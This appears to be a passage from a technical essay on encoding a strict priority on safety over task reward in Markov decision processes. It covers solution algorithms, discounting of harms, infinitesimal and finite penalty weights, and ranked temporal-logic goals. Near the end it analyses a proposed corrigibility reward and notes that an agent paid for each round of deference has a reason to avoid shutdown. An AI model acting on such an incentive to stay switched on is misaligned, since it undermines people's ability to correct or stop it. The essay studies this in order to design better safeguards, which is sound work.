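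Value iteration has the opposite rounding error. Its estimate for X stops changing at about −9.999999999999995, which is slightly better than −10, so a program will choose a even if it runs until its estimates stop changing. Storing γ as the fraction 9/10 preserves the tie for policy iteration, but not for value iteration, whose estimates never reach −10 in exact arithmetic.

### Solving one level at a time

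Shakerinava and colleagues' proof from the previous section suggests repairing this by solving the safety level first, keeping only its optimal actions, and then solving the task level with those. In the counterexample, the safety level gives −10 for both X and Y, so a and b both remain. At the task level, a is worth 0 and b is worth 4.5, so the agent chooses b. The maximum at each level is now an ordinary maximum over a fixed set of actions, so the contraction proof applies again.

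But this requires the correct set of actions. If we solve the safety level by value iteration and stop after a million passes, action a still looks safer than action b, and we wrongly delete b. We can avoid this by keeping every action whose value is within some tolerance of the best. If each estimate is within 0.01 of the truth, two tied actions can appear up to 0.02 apart, so a tolerance of 0.02 keeps both. In the counterexample, 65 passes are enough to bring each estimate within 0.01.

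The same tolerance may also keep an action that is really worse by up to 0.04. Every finite MDP has a smallest nonzero gap between the best safety value and the others, and a tolerance well below that gap, with estimates to match, gives exactly the right sets. However, the designer usually doesn't know the gap in advance. (A designer can also choose a larger tolerance on purpose, as slack.)

*Multi-Objective MDPs with Conditional Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib, 2015) uses this method in an algorithm called lexicographic value iteration (LVI). At each level, LVI runs value iteration until the change between passes is small enough to guarantee a chosen accuracy. It then deletes actions whose values fall short of the best by more than a set tolerance. The convergence proof assumes that all higher levels have converged, but LVI only brings them close to convergence.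 If the tolerance is set to zero, which LVI permits, it deletes b and returns the wrong policy, whatever accuracy the user chooses.

*Solving Multi-Objective MDP with Lexicographic Preference* (Li and Sun, 2017) criticises LVI for having no guarantee and says that an adversarially designed MDP can make it perform arbitrarily badly. At zero tolerance, the counterexample is such an MDP, because we can make Y's task reward as large as we like.

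Solving the levels separately takes longer than solving one weighted sum, but not by much. Wray and colleagues tested LVI on road maps from ten US cities. The car should save time when its driver is attentive and reduce fatigue when the driver is tired, so the order of the levels depends on the state. These are some of the computing times in seconds:

| City | States | Weighted sum | LVI | LVI on a graphics processor |
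|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 400 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Austin | 1,880 | 99.4 | 433.3 | 29.8 |
| Boston | 2,764 | 10,595.5 | 11,480.9 | 393.2 |
| New York | 3,608 | 14,521.8 | 16,218.5 | 525.7 |

Austin had the largest ratio, with LVI taking 4.4 times as long as the weighted sum. In New York it took only 12% longer.

We don't need a tolerance if we solve each level exactly, using fractions and either policy iteration or linear programming. *Linear Programming Representations and Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) applies the same principle to MDPs with uncertain transition probabilities. It maximises a long list of linear objectives in order, each over the solutions that maximise all the earlier ones.

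Policy iteration may be a poor choice for large problems, though. *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that the number of rounds it needs can grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the MDP, even if every action has only one possible outcome. This settles the question that the 2012 paper on the simplex method left open. The simplex method's bound for these MDPs still holds.

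### Backward induction over a finite horizon

If the run has a known last step, comparing whole vectors is correct and there is no need to finish one level before starting the next. Li and Sun's 2017 algorithm, FLMDP, starts at the end of the run, where all remaining values are zero, and works backwards one step at a time. At each step and in each state, it does the following:

1. Calculate the safety value of every action from the values already found for the next step.
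2. Keep the actions with the highest safety value.
3. Among these, keep the ones with the highest value at the next level, and continue until no levels remain.

Li and Sun prove by induction that the resulting policy is optimal. They assume that from step t + 1 onwards, no policy has lexicographically higher values than the one the algorithm found. Averaging these values over the next state and adding a reward preserves their order. So no policy can do better at step t than the best action followed by the policy already found.

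Apart from the discount factor, these are the calculations that value iteration performs in the counterexample. Here, the values for the next step are final before the algorithm uses them, so if the arithmetic is exact, the results are exact and any ties are real.

Li and Sun developed FLMDP for problems where the average outcome matters less than the bad ones. An investment fund, for example, might first maximize its 5% quantile (the result it falls below in only 5% of cases), and then its 25% quantile. For each quantile, the algorithm tries a candidate for the best achievable result and gives a reward of 1 for ending at least that well. It then solves the lexicographic problem, checks whether the candidate was too high or too low, and halves the range of candidates.

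A finite horizon can also repair an undiscounted problem. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max–Sum Costs* (Zhang, Muhammetkulyyev and colleagues, 2025) studies a robot that must reach a goal. The robot's first priority is to minimise the expected value of the highest single-step cost, and its second is to minimise the total cost.

Under the first objective, the robot can sometimes wait without adding to its cost. Suppose it has already incurred a cost of 20, and it can either wait at a cost of 20 or reach the goal at a cost of 30. Waiting doesn't raise the maximum, so the Bellman equation for this state is J = min(J, 30), where J is the expected highest cost. Every number up to 30 is a solution. Value iteration starting from zero stays at zero, so the robot waits forever.

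Zhang and colleagues therefore limit the run to H steps and impose a large penalty if the robot hasn't reached the goal by then. Their algorithm includes the number of steps left and the highest cost so far in the state, and works backwards through the levels. At each level it keeps all actions within a small tolerance of the best. Each step can add up to this tolerance to the robot's expected highest cost, so over 200 steps that cost may exceed the optimum by up to 200 times the tolerance. Tracking the steps left also adds computation, because with H = 200 it multiplies the number of states by 201.

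They tested the method on a grid where the robot often slips into a neighbouring cell. Two gateways connect the left and right halves, one with a penalty of 90 and the other with a penalty of 30. Every other cell has a penalty of 20. In the run they report, the robot took 28 moves and used the lower-penalty gateway. It entered that gateway five times, but the repeat entries made no difference to the first objective because the maximum penalty was already 30. In a second test, the robot also had to visit certain cells in order and avoid another, and it again used the lower-penalty gateway. These runs illustrate the intended behaviour, but one run per test is little evidence of how reliably it occurs.

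Completing the mission is supposed to take priority over both objectives, but in the first test Zhang and colleagues enforce this with a finite failure penalty of one million. Using the lower-cost gateway reduces the highest cost from 90 to 30, a saving of 60, so the robot would choose it even if that raised the probability of failure by up to about 0.006 percentage points.

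## Discounting harms and rewards at different levels

If both levels share one real discount factor, strict priority applies to discounted harm rather than to the probability of harm. Suppose γ = 0.99 and the delivery robot has to choose between a 1% risk of injuring someone now and a 2% risk 100 steps from now. The discounted harm is 0.01 for the first option and 0.02 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.0073, for the second. The robot therefore takes the 2% risk, and no difference in task reward can reverse that choice.

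### One discount factor for both levels

The 2% risk becomes preferable to a 1% risk now once it is 69 steps away. At 459 steps, even a certain injury counts for less than the 1% risk now. If the robot makes ten decisions per second, 459 steps take about 46 seconds.

Discounting also makes it valuable to delay a harm, even if the delay doesn't make the harm less likely. If a 1% risk is unavoidable, postponing it by one step reduces the discounted harm from 0.01 to 0.0099. This reduction would be worth 0.0001λ units of task reward under a finite penalty weight λ, but under strict priority it is worth more than any amount, so the robot would abandon every delivery to postpone the risk by one step.

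Whether this is a mistake depends on what the discount factor stands for. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, distinguish environments with their own discount factor from those where the designer adds one. Random termination is one natural source of a discount factor. If something outside the agent's control ends the run with probability 1 − γ at every step, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted value. A robot with a 1% chance of being switched off at each step has a 37% chance of still running after 100 steps, so 0.0073 is the actual probability that the later option injures someone. But Dewanto and Gallagher note that a constant γ may describe termination badly if the chance of termination depends on the state or the action. And if the designer chose 0.99 only to keep the sums finite, the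 discounting just gives less weight to people injured later.

### An infinitesimal discount factor

Value iteration doesn't converge in the order topology with a real discount factor γ such as 0.9, but with the infinitesimal γ = ε it does converge in the Laurent series and the Levi-Civita field. After k passes the error is at most εᵏ times its initial size, and this bound eventually falls below any positive number in those fields.

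The drawback is that discounting by ε at each step gives future rewards almost no weight. A task reward of a million on the next step is worth 1,000,000ε now, which is less than any positive real reward on the current step. Discounting also weakens the priority on safety. A penalty of ω for an injury on the next step is discounted to εω = 1, so the robot would accept a certain injury on the next step in exchange for a task reward of 2 on the current one. If the injury is two steps away, the discounted penalty is only ε.

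A larger penalty postpones the problem. With a penalty of ω⁵, injuries up to four steps away take priority over today's task reward, but an injury five steps away again has a discounted penalty of only 1. For safety to take priority at every delay, the penalty would have to be larger than every power of ω. The fields in which εᵏ tends to zero contain no such number, because its reciprocal would be a positive number smaller than every εᵏ. So an infinitesimal γ can't give both convergence and priority for safety at every delay.

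### Blackwell optimality

A discount factor infinitesimally below 1 instead makes the distant future matter more than the present. This is the established use of infinitesimals in MDP theory, although most of the literature describes it with limits. David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has a Blackwell optimal policy, which is optimal for every real γ close enough to 1 and therefore also at γ = 1 − ε.

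Consider three jobs with ordinary real rewards:

| Job | Rewards | Value at γ = 0.99 | Value at γ = 1 − ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 1 per step | 100 | ω |
| Bonus | 5 on the first step, then 1 per step | 104 | ω + 4 |
| Training | nothing for 100 steps, then 2 per step | 73.2 | 2ω − 200 + 9,900ε − … |

At γ = 0.99, the bonus job is the best and the training job is the worst. At γ = 1 − ε, the training job is the best, and would be even if the bonus were a billion. The bonus job then ranks second because of its bonus.

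The values in the last column are examples of the Laurent expansion of a policy's value. As Dewanto and Gallagher explain, any policy's value in a finite MDP has the form

V = g/(1 − γ) + b + e(γ)

where e(γ) tends to zero as γ tends to 1. Here g is the gain, which is the average reward per step in the long run, and b is the bias, which is the total by which rewards exceed or fall short of that average. The training job has a gain of 2 and falls short of it by 2 on each of the first 100 steps, so its bias is −200. With γ = 1 − ε, the expansion becomes gω + b plus an infinitesimal. Comparing two values therefore means comparing their gains first and their biases only if the gains are equal. This is a lexicographic order, even though the designer specified only one ordinary reward.

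Two policies can have equal gains and biases but different values. For example, a single reward of 1 has a gain of 0 and a bias of 1 whether it comes now or on the next step, but its value is 1 in the first case and 1 − ε in the second. In 1969, Arthur Veinott introduced a series of criteria that compare successively more terms of the expansion. A policy is n-discount optimal if its advantage over any other policy, divided by (1 − γ)ⁿ, has a limit of at least zero as γ tends to 1. The criterion for n = −1 compares gains, the one for n = 0 also compares biases, and so on. Dewanto and Gallagher report Veinott's result that once n equals the number of states, the criterion is equivalent to Blackwell optimality, so finitely many terms are enough to find the best policy.

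A real-valued discount factor can have the same effect if it is large enough. Grand-Clément and Petrik show that every finite MDP has a "Blackwell discount factor", a threshold above which any discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal. For the three jobs, this threshold is about 0.9934. If training took longer, the threshold would be closer to 1.

Large discount factors have a practical drawback, however. In an example from *Average Reward Adjusted Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an average reward of 1 adds 1/0.01 = 100 to the value of every state at γ = 0.99. A learner has to detect differences in bias on top of this shared amount. There is also a limit in principle. Boone and Tuynman (2025) prove in *Learning higher order optimalities in MDPs* that a learner that knows the MDP only through samples can achieve a condition between gain and bias optimality, but none of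 the finer ones. In their example, two rewards of exactly 2 look like 2.10 and 1.96 to the learner, so it misses the tie that the finer criteria are supposed to break.

### Infinite totals and infinite penalties

Blackwell's theory assumes real rewards, and safety can lose its strict priority when a designer combines γ = 1 − ε with an injury penalty of ω. A task reward of 1 per step forever is then worth exactly ω. If the robot injures someone on the first step and then earns 1 per step forever, the total is ω − ω = 0, the same as for doing nothing. With a reward of 2 per step, the total is ω, so the robot accepts the certain injury.

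Safety no longer has priority over the average task reward. A penalty of λω wouldn't restore it for any finite λ, because the robot would treat one injury as equal to λ units of task reward per step. This is the weighted sum again, with average reward in place of total reward. Avoiding injuries still takes priority only if they recur at a fixed rate. A 1% risk of injury on every step gives an expected total penalty of 0.01ω × ω = 0.01ω², which exceeds any total of bounded task rewards.

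The penalty for a single injury therefore has to be of higher order than ω. The obvious choice is ω², which gives the expected number of injuries priority over all task reward but also gives great weight to their timing. The penalty for an injury on the next step is discounted to (1 − ε)ω² = ω² − ω, so delaying an injury by one step reduces the penalty by ω, as much as an extra task reward of 1 on every step forever is worth. A robot that receives a task reward of 1 per step would give up half of it forever to delay an unavoidable injury by one step.

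A penalty of ω^(3/2) avoids this. Here the fractional exponents of the Levi-Civita field are useful. If an injury has probability p and happens after t steps, its cost is

pω^(3/2)(1 − ε)ᵗ = pω^(3/2) − ptω^(1/2) + …

Task reward contributes gω + b plus an infinitesimal. When policies cause only a finite expected number of injuries, the robot compares them first by that number, then by average task reward, then by the timing of the injuries, and last by the bias of the task reward. Each of these has a different power of ω, so an improvement in one can't make up for a loss in an earlier one. If injuries recur at a fixed rate, the robot compares that rate before the other four, because its contribution is a multiple of ω^(5/2).

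### Separate discount factors

Another option is to discount harms less than task rewards, but delay still reduces how much a harm counts if the safety discount factor is below 1. Suppose γ is 0.9999 for safety and 0.99 for the task. The 2% risk in 100 steps then counts as 0.0198, so the robot correctly prefers the 1% risk now. But it would prefer the 2% risk if that risk were at least 6,932 steps away. It would also still sacrifice any amount of task reward to postpone an unavoidable risk by one step. The postponement now reduces discounted harm by a hundred times less, but under strict priority any reduction outweighs task reward.

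With vectors one can simply set the safety discount to 1. With numbers in an ordered field one can't, because multiplication treats the levels alike. Write a value as u₁ω + u₂, where u₁ is the safety part and u₂ the task part. Multiplying it by c₀ + c₁ε gives

(c₀ + c₁ε)(u₁ω + u₂) = c₀u₁ω + (c₁u₁ + c₀u₂) + c₁u₂ε

The last term is infinitesimal and can only break ties. Without it, multiplication acts on the vector (u₁, u₂) as the matrix with rows (c₀, 0) and (c₁, c₀). For example, multiplying by 0.9 + 0.5ε turns −2ω + 10 into −1.8ω + 8. The c₁ entry can add some of the harm to the task level, but the diagonal entries scale both levels by c₀. Higher powers of ε in the multiplier affect only the infinitesimal part. An infinite multiplier would raise task reward to the safety level.

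The matrix that Shakerinava and colleagues derive for a single unsafe outcome has rows (1, 0) and (r(e), γ(e)). A field element can have this effect only if c₀ equals both 1 and γ(e), which requires γ(e) = 1. Changing the representation doesn't help, because changes that preserve all preferences don't alter the diagonal entries.

If γ(e) is 1, multiplying by 1 + r(e)ε and then adding r(e) reproduces the matrix equation up to an infinitesimal. In the earlier example, the robot earned 3 and then faced a continuation with utility (−0.1, 4.5). The calculation is

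3 + (1 + 3ε)(−0.1ω + 4.5) = −0.1ω + 7.2 + 13.5ε

which agrees with the vector (−0.1, 7.2) found there.

A designer who wants to keep a single real discount factor could instead let the penalty grow with time. If an injury at step t has a penalty of ω/γᵗ, the discount cancels the growth, and the penalty's present value is always ω. At γ = 0.99, the penalty after 100 steps is about 2.73ω before discounting. But the reward then depends on the time as well as the state and action, so the state has to include the number of steps taken for the model to remain an MDP. If the run is endless, this makes the number of states infinite, and the results for finite MDPs no longer apply.

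### The undiscounted safety level

In Shakerinava and colleagues' model, the discount of 1 at the safety level follows from the axioms. The first entry of the utility is −1 for any run that ends in an injury, however late the injury happens. Adding a safe event to the start of the run must leave that entry at −1, so the entry can't be discounted. If Temporal γ-Indifference also applied to unsafe outcomes, both levels would have the same discount factor, but with γ below 1 a later injury would then be better than an earlier one.

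The theorem about optimal policies in the May 2025 preprint assumes discounts below 1, so it does not cover this model, which has a discount of exactly 1. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 version still includes the general claim that optimal policies in this setting keep many desirable properties of optimal policies for scalar rewards.

The preprint's proof uses the assumption to keep the values at each level bounded and to apply the ordinary theorem for discounted MDPs to one level at a time. Safety values are bounded even without the assumption, because they are probabilities and so lie between 0 and 1. The ordinary theorem does need a replacement, but there is a short one for the probability of ever causing harm.

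Let H(s) be the lowest probability of ever causing an injury that any policy can achieve from state s, with H = 1 once an injury has happened. Suppose we keep only the actions in each state that minimise the expected H of the next state. Under any policy that uses only these actions, the expected value of H stays the same from one step to the next. At any later step, H is 1 on runs where an injury has happened and at least 0 on all others, so the probability of an injury by then can't exceed the initial H(s). This holds at every step, so the policy achieves the minimum. A policy that might use any other action has a probability of injury above the minimum in the state where it uses that action.

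All policies that use only the remaining actions are therefore equally safe. If γ(e) is below 1 for every event, the task level is an ordinary discounted MDP, and the rest of the preprint's proof works. The theorem's conclusion then holds for the model with one unsafe outcome, even though that model doesn't satisfy the theorem's stated assumption. If the task level is also undiscounted, waiting can cause the same problem as it did for the robot that minimised its highest cost. For a robot that can earn 5 at any time but may also wait, waiting once more always looks as good as earning the 5 now.

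The argument also depends on the first priority being to avoid something. If it is to reach something, an agent can choose an action that looks optimal in every state and still fail. *Stochastic Games with Lexicographic Reachability-Safety Objectives* (Chatterjee, Katoen and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that face both chance and an opponent and have several ranked priorities of these two kinds. Part of its example needs no opponent and has two states, q and r. The first priority is to reach a target, and the second is to avoid a forbidden set. From q, the agent can only go to r. From r, its best move reaches the target with probability 1/2 and avoids the forbidden set with probability 1/4. Going back to q appears equally good, because the agent can return to r and make the best move then. But if it goes back every time, it never reaches the target.

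Chatterjee and colleagues fix this by adding a reachability condition to the requirement that every action be locally optimal. They prove that deterministic optimal strategies exist and that the agent needs to remember only which objectives it has already met or violated. For instance, an agent that has already entered a forbidden region has no further reason to avoid it. In the model with one unsafe outcome, an injury ends the run, so the agent has no such history to remember.

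The same loops affect computation. For a state where the robot idles, the undiscounted Bellman equation for the probability of injury is H = H, which every number satisfies. After k passes, value iteration starting from zero gives the lowest achievable probability of injury within k steps, which converges to the right answer as k grows. If the iteration starts from 1 instead, the estimate for the idle state stays at 1 forever. Even when it starts from zero, stopping early can wrongly favor the action whose harm comes later, as in the four-state counterexample.

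*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) deals with such loops in problems where an agent must reach a goal at the lowest cost. A dead end is a state from which the goal is unreachable. If the agent can avoid dead ends from its known starting state, giving them an infinite cost causes little trouble. Ordinary value iteration over all states never finishes, because the estimated costs of dead ends grow without limit. However, a search that starts from the initial state with underestimates of the costs eventually drops dead ends from its plan.

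If every policy risks a dead end, all expected costs are infinite. Kolobov and colleagues give the example of climbing Mount Everest, where no plan removes the risk of death. They therefore first maximise the probability of reaching the goal, then minimise the expected cost among only the policies that achieve that maximum. To find that probability, their algorithm applies the Bellman equation repeatedly until the estimates stop changing. It then builds a graph of all the actions that look best and checks it for traps, which are sets of states where the agent could circulate without reaching the goal. If the estimates are wrong, removing the traps changes them, and the algorithm repeats the process.

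An undiscounted safety level has another weakness when some risk remains on every step of an endless run. Suppose one policy has a 0.1% risk of injury per step and another has a 10% risk. Both eventually cause an injury with probability 1, so both have a utility of (−1, 0), and the robot has no reason to prefer the safer one. A penalty of minus infinity produced the same tie between routes A and B. With γ = 0.99 on the safety level, the discounted probabilities of injury are about 0.09 and 0.92, which restores the right order but also brings back the preference for late harm over early harm. With γ = 1 − ε, they are 1 − 999ε and 1 − 9ε to first order, where 999 and 9 are the expected numbers of safe steps before the injury. An infinitesimal discount on safety therefore ranks policies by the probability of ever causing an injury, and by the delay only when those probabilities are equal.

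## Replacing an infinite penalty by a large finite one

With a finite penalty weight λ, value iteration converges as usual and a computer can use ordinary arithmetic. In a finite MDP, a large enough λ also gives the same optimal policies as strict priority. How large λ must be depends on the smallest nonzero difference in harm between two policies, which a designer rarely knows.

### The R/δ bound

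Take a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 and a fixed starting state. Each policy π has an expected discounted task reward T(π) and an expected discounted harm H(π), and its score is T(π) − λH(π). There are finitely many deterministic policies. Let R be the difference between their highest and lowest task values, and let δ be the smallest nonzero difference between any two of their harms. (If they all cause the same harm, any λ works.)

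Suppose λ is greater than R/δ, and compare two deterministic policies:

- If one causes less harm, the difference is at least δ, which gives it an advantage of at least λδ. Its task value is lower by at most R. Since λδ exceeds R, it has the higher score.
- If both cause the same harm, the penalties cancel and the one with the higher task value has the higher score.

So the score ranks the deterministic policies in the same order as strict priority does. Randomising doesn't change the optimum, because a randomised policy's task value, harm and score are all averages over deterministic policies. A randomised policy can reach the highest score only if every policy it mixes is optimal.

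For the four delivery routes, the bound is 9/0.01 = 900, which equals the threshold found earlier. With several steps, the bound can be higher than the threshold. When the robot that moves between a depot and a street starts on the street, task values range from 6 to 20, and the two closest harms are 0.015 and 0.02. The bound is therefore 14/0.005 = 2,800, but the strict-priority policy has the highest score once λ exceeds 600.

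A weight λ below R/δ still limits the harm. If π has the highest score and π* is the strict-priority optimum, then λ(H(π) − H(π*)) is at most T(π) − T(π*), which is at most R. So H(π) exceeds the lowest possible harm by at most R/λ, whatever the value of δ. With R = 9 and λ = 1,000,000, the extra risk is at most nine in a million.

### How small δ can be

Finding δ requires comparing all the deterministic policies and knowing the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know. δ can also be extremely small, even in an ordinary-looking MDP.

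Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 1 immediately and leads into a chain of fifty states. The run ends safely with probability 1/2 in each state and otherwise continues, and continuing from the fiftieth state causes an injury. The alternative action is safe and gives no reward. At γ = 0.9, the risky action's discounted harm is 0.45⁵⁰, or about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁸. The robot refuses the risky action only if λ exceeds about 2.2 × 10¹⁷, and each additional state in the chain multiplies this threshold by about 2.2.

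A designer who knows only how finely the probabilities are specified can still calculate a safe weight. Suppose there are n states, and γ, the harms and the transition probabilities are all fractions with denominator M. By Cramer's rule, each policy's harm is a whole number divided by a determinant smaller than (2M²)ⁿ. Two unequal harms therefore differ by more than 1/(2M²)²ⁿ, so λ = R(2M²)²ⁿ is always large enough. But with ten states and M = 100, this weight is about 10⁸⁶R.

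Weights this large matter only to someone who takes strict priority literally. In the chain, a robot with λ = 1,000,000 takes an action with a less than 10⁻¹⁵ chance of ever injuring anyone.

### When no finite weight is enough

The proof needs a smallest gap in harm, and a continuous choice may not have one. Suppose the robot chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns a task reward of x and causes an expected harm of x². Strict priority requires x = 0. The score is

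x − λx² = 1/(4λ) − λ(x − 1/(2λ))²

For any λ of at least 1/2, the best speed is 1/(2λ), which is never 0. At λ = 1,000 it is 0.0005.

This happens because harm shrinks to zero faster than reward as the robot slows down, so the reward per unit of harm, 1/x, has no upper limit. If the harm were x instead of x², every λ above 1 would give the right answer, even though there would still be no smallest positive harm.

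An infinite penalty doesn't solve this problem by itself. The same algebra holds in any ordered field, so with λ = ω the best speed is ε/2, which is still positive. The robot stops only if its speed must be a real number, because then ωx exceeds 1 for every positive speed x, which makes the score negative.

The same thing can happen in a finite MDP if the policy has to treat different states alike. A robot that can't tell two junctions apart must take a shortcut with the same probability x at both. Suppose the first shortcut earns 1 and an injury happens only if the robot takes both. Ignoring discounting, the expected reward is then x and the risk is x². Neural networks also link an agent's behaviour in different states, so the R/δ bound doesn't automatically apply to the policies they can represent.

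### Loss of precision

In standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, neighbouring numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so adding a task reward of 1 to a penalty of −10¹⁷ gives −10¹⁷ again. Two policies that are both certain to injure someone then get the same total, even if one earns a task reward of 1 and the other earns 4. In the 32-bit numbers common in neural networks, a reward of 1 is already lost to rounding when added to a penalty of −10⁸.

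Routes without risk are unaffected, because their penalty is zero. The error appears when some harm is unavoidable and the task reward should decide between equally harmful actions. If harms are close to 1 and differences of 1 in task reward matter, λ has to stay below about 9 × 10¹⁵ in 64-bit arithmetic. The fifty-state chain requires a λ over twenty times larger than that, so if an MDP contains both the chain and an unavoidable injury, no value of λ handles both correctly. Storing harm and task reward as separate numbers, or using arithmetic with infinitesimals, preserves the task reward.

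### Ranked goals over infinite runs

An ω-regular objective is a condition on an infinite run that a finite automaton can check, such as "never enter a dangerous area" or "keep returning to a charger". Designers often write such conditions in linear temporal logic, a notation with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Lexicographic Omega-Regular Objectives*, translate a ranked list of them into one ordinary reward, so that standard learning algorithms can pursue it. The translation works as follows:

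1. One automaton per objective follows the run and marks certain transitions as progress. A run meets an objective if it makes progress on it infinitely often.
2. A tracker remembers which objectives have made progress since the agent last "cashed in".
3. When the agent cashes in, the run ends with a small probability 1 − ζ and pays the total weight of those objectives. Otherwise the tracker resets and the run continues.

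The expected reward is then close to a weighted sum of the probabilities of meeting each objective. The lowest-priority objective has weight 1, and each higher one has at least 1 + 1/p times the weight of the one below it, where p is the smallest nonzero difference between two deterministic policies' probabilities of meeting the same objective. With p = 0.01 and three objectives, the weights are 1, 101 and 10,201.

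This extends the R/δ argument, with R = 1 and δ = p, to more levels. Suppose one policy is ahead of another by at least p at some level and equal to it at every higher level. Its advantage there is worth at least (1 + p) times the next level's weight. That offsets the largest possible loss at the next level and leaves p times that level's weight to offset losses at the levels below, where the same argument applies.

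Finite weights also handle estimation errors better than infinite ones. The payment slightly overestimates the probabilities, because the agent can collect it for progress that later stops. As Hahn and colleagues point out, comparing these estimates lexicographically would fail, since any error at the top level, however small, would outweigh all real differences below it. An infinite weight would have the same problem. Finite weights tolerate an error of e in each probability if e times the sum of the weights is less than p, and a ζ close enough to 1 ensures this.

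In their experiments, the weights differed by a factor of only 10 or 20 between levels. A factor of 20 satisfies the condition if p is at least 1/19, but the team tuned the parameters by hand to minimise training time. In one test, a robot on a 4 × 7 grid moved one or two fields at a time, at random. Its first goal was to keep visiting one of two pairs of fields, its second to avoid danger and its third to reach a charger. The learned policy met these goals with probabilities of 1, 0.75 and 0.25. When safety came first, the learned policy always avoided danger, kept visiting a pair of fields with probability 0.5 and never reached the charger. Both results match the optimum that the team worked out by hand. Modest weights can therefore be enough in small problems, although the proof doesn't guarantee that these particular weights will work.

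The journal version, *Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023), lets designers combine ranked and weighted goals. It also quotes a worst-case bound on how close to 1 the discount factor γ must be for a discounted learner to find a policy that is optimal without discounting. For ten states and transition probabilities that are fractions with denominators of at most 100, the bound guarantees this only when γ is within about 10⁻⁴²⁰ of 1, while the 2021 experiments used γ = 0.999.

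Later work replaces discounted reward with average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates single objectives into average rewards in a way that preserves the optimal policies. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) adds a second level. The agent maximises a separate average reward among the policies most likely to meet the objective.

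### Nayebi's weight gaps

A corrigible agent lets people correct it or shut it down. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes to achieve this with a weighted sum of five terms, in order of priority:

1. Deference: +1 for waiting for human approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works.
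3. Truthfulness: +1 if all the agent's messages are true, −1 otherwise.
4. Caution: a penalty of up to 1 for changing how well a set of other goals could be achieved.
5. Task reward, between −B and B.

The weights must satisfy α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅ > 0 and three further conditions, in which c is the size of the smallest nonzero caution penalty:

- α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₃ > α₄/2 + Bα₅
- α₄ > (2B/c)α₅

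The last condition is the R/δ bound with R = 2B and δ = c. For B = 1 and c = 0.01, weights of 304, 203, 202, 201 and 1 are enough. The weights can be this small because the deference and truthfulness terms depend on what the agent itself does and says. Replacing an unapproved action with waiting changes the first term by 2, whereas changing routes might alter the risk of injury by only a billionth.

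For a single decision, Nayebi proves that an optimal agent always waits for approval, tells the truth and incurs no caution penalty. Nayebi replaces each violation with compliant behaviour and shows that the score rises. The proof assumes that there is always a truthful message that brings the caution penalty to zero, which is doubtful when the action the human approves has a large effect.

The theorem for several rounds has a more serious limitation. Changing one decision can affect all later rounds. Each round's score lies between −W and W, where W = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅, so the proof allows for a worst-case loss of E = 2Wγ/(1 − γ) over the later rounds. The gain from correcting a violation must exceed E at every level. Nayebi states that suitable weights exist for γ below 1/3 if c = 1, and for smaller γ if c is smaller.

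But the conditions can all hold only if γ < 1/11. The caution level requires cα₄ − 2Bα₅ > E, so α₄ and the larger weights α₂ and α₃ all exceed E. The deference level requires 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅ > E, so α₁ exceeds α₃ + α₄/2 + E/2, which is more than 2E. Adding these bounds gives W > 5E = 10Wγ/(1 − γ), which is possible only if γ < 1/11. With c = 0.01, the same calculation gives γ < 1/902.

An agent with such a discount factor gives little weight to rewards beyond the next step. The theorem's bound on the probability of failure also has the sum of 1/γᵗ over all rounds as a factor. For ten rounds with γ below 1/11, this sum is over 2.5 billion, so the bound is useful only if the errors in the learned terms and the planning are tiny.

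For larger γ, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards. But if each round's score is between −C and C, correcting one violation gains at most 2C and can lose up to 2Cγ/(1 − γ) in later rounds. When γ ≥ 1/2, the maximum loss is at least as large as the maximum gain.

A different scoring rule avoids the problem. Suppose full compliance is always possible and scores 0 at every safety level, including after shutdown, while violations score below 0. Later rounds can then make up for a violation only through task reward. The agent complies if the penalty for every violation exceeds 2Bα₅/(1 − γ), which is the same R/δ condition as before. At γ = 0.99, with B = 1 and c = 0.01, α₄ has to exceed 20,000α₅. Scoring compliance at 0 also matters for shutdown, because an agent that earns +1 for every round of deference has a reason to stay switched on unless it receives the same reward after shutdown.

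### The order over all policies

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that no single real-valued Markovian reward (one that depends only on the current state and action) can express a lexicographic objective, except in degenerate cases, such as when one of two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. This result seems to contradict the R/δ bound.

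The proof supposes that a single reward expresses the lexicographic order. Such a reward would never favour a policy over a safer one. An earlier theorem by Skalse and others shows that it must then rank all policies exactly as the safety reward does. It therefore can't separate two equally safe policies with different task values, whereas the lexicographic order does.

The two results are compatible because Skalse and Abate require the reward to put all policies in the right order, including randomised ones, while the R/δ bound covers only deterministic policies and the optimum. At λ = 1,000, the four delivery routes are in the right order, but a coin toss between A and C scores 2, which is more than D's 1, even though it carries a 0.5% risk of injury and D carries none. A larger λ corrects this case, but for any finite λ, a policy that takes A rarely enough and C otherwise still scores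 nearly 4. With a penalty of ω, every such mixture scores less than D.

Skalse and Abate agree that the problem is easy if only the optimal policy matters. One can make any deterministic policy optimal by giving its actions a reward of 0 and all others −1, although this requires knowing the policy in advance. They ask for a reward that captures the whole ordering of policies because training in complex environments seldom finds the optimal one, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training does find.

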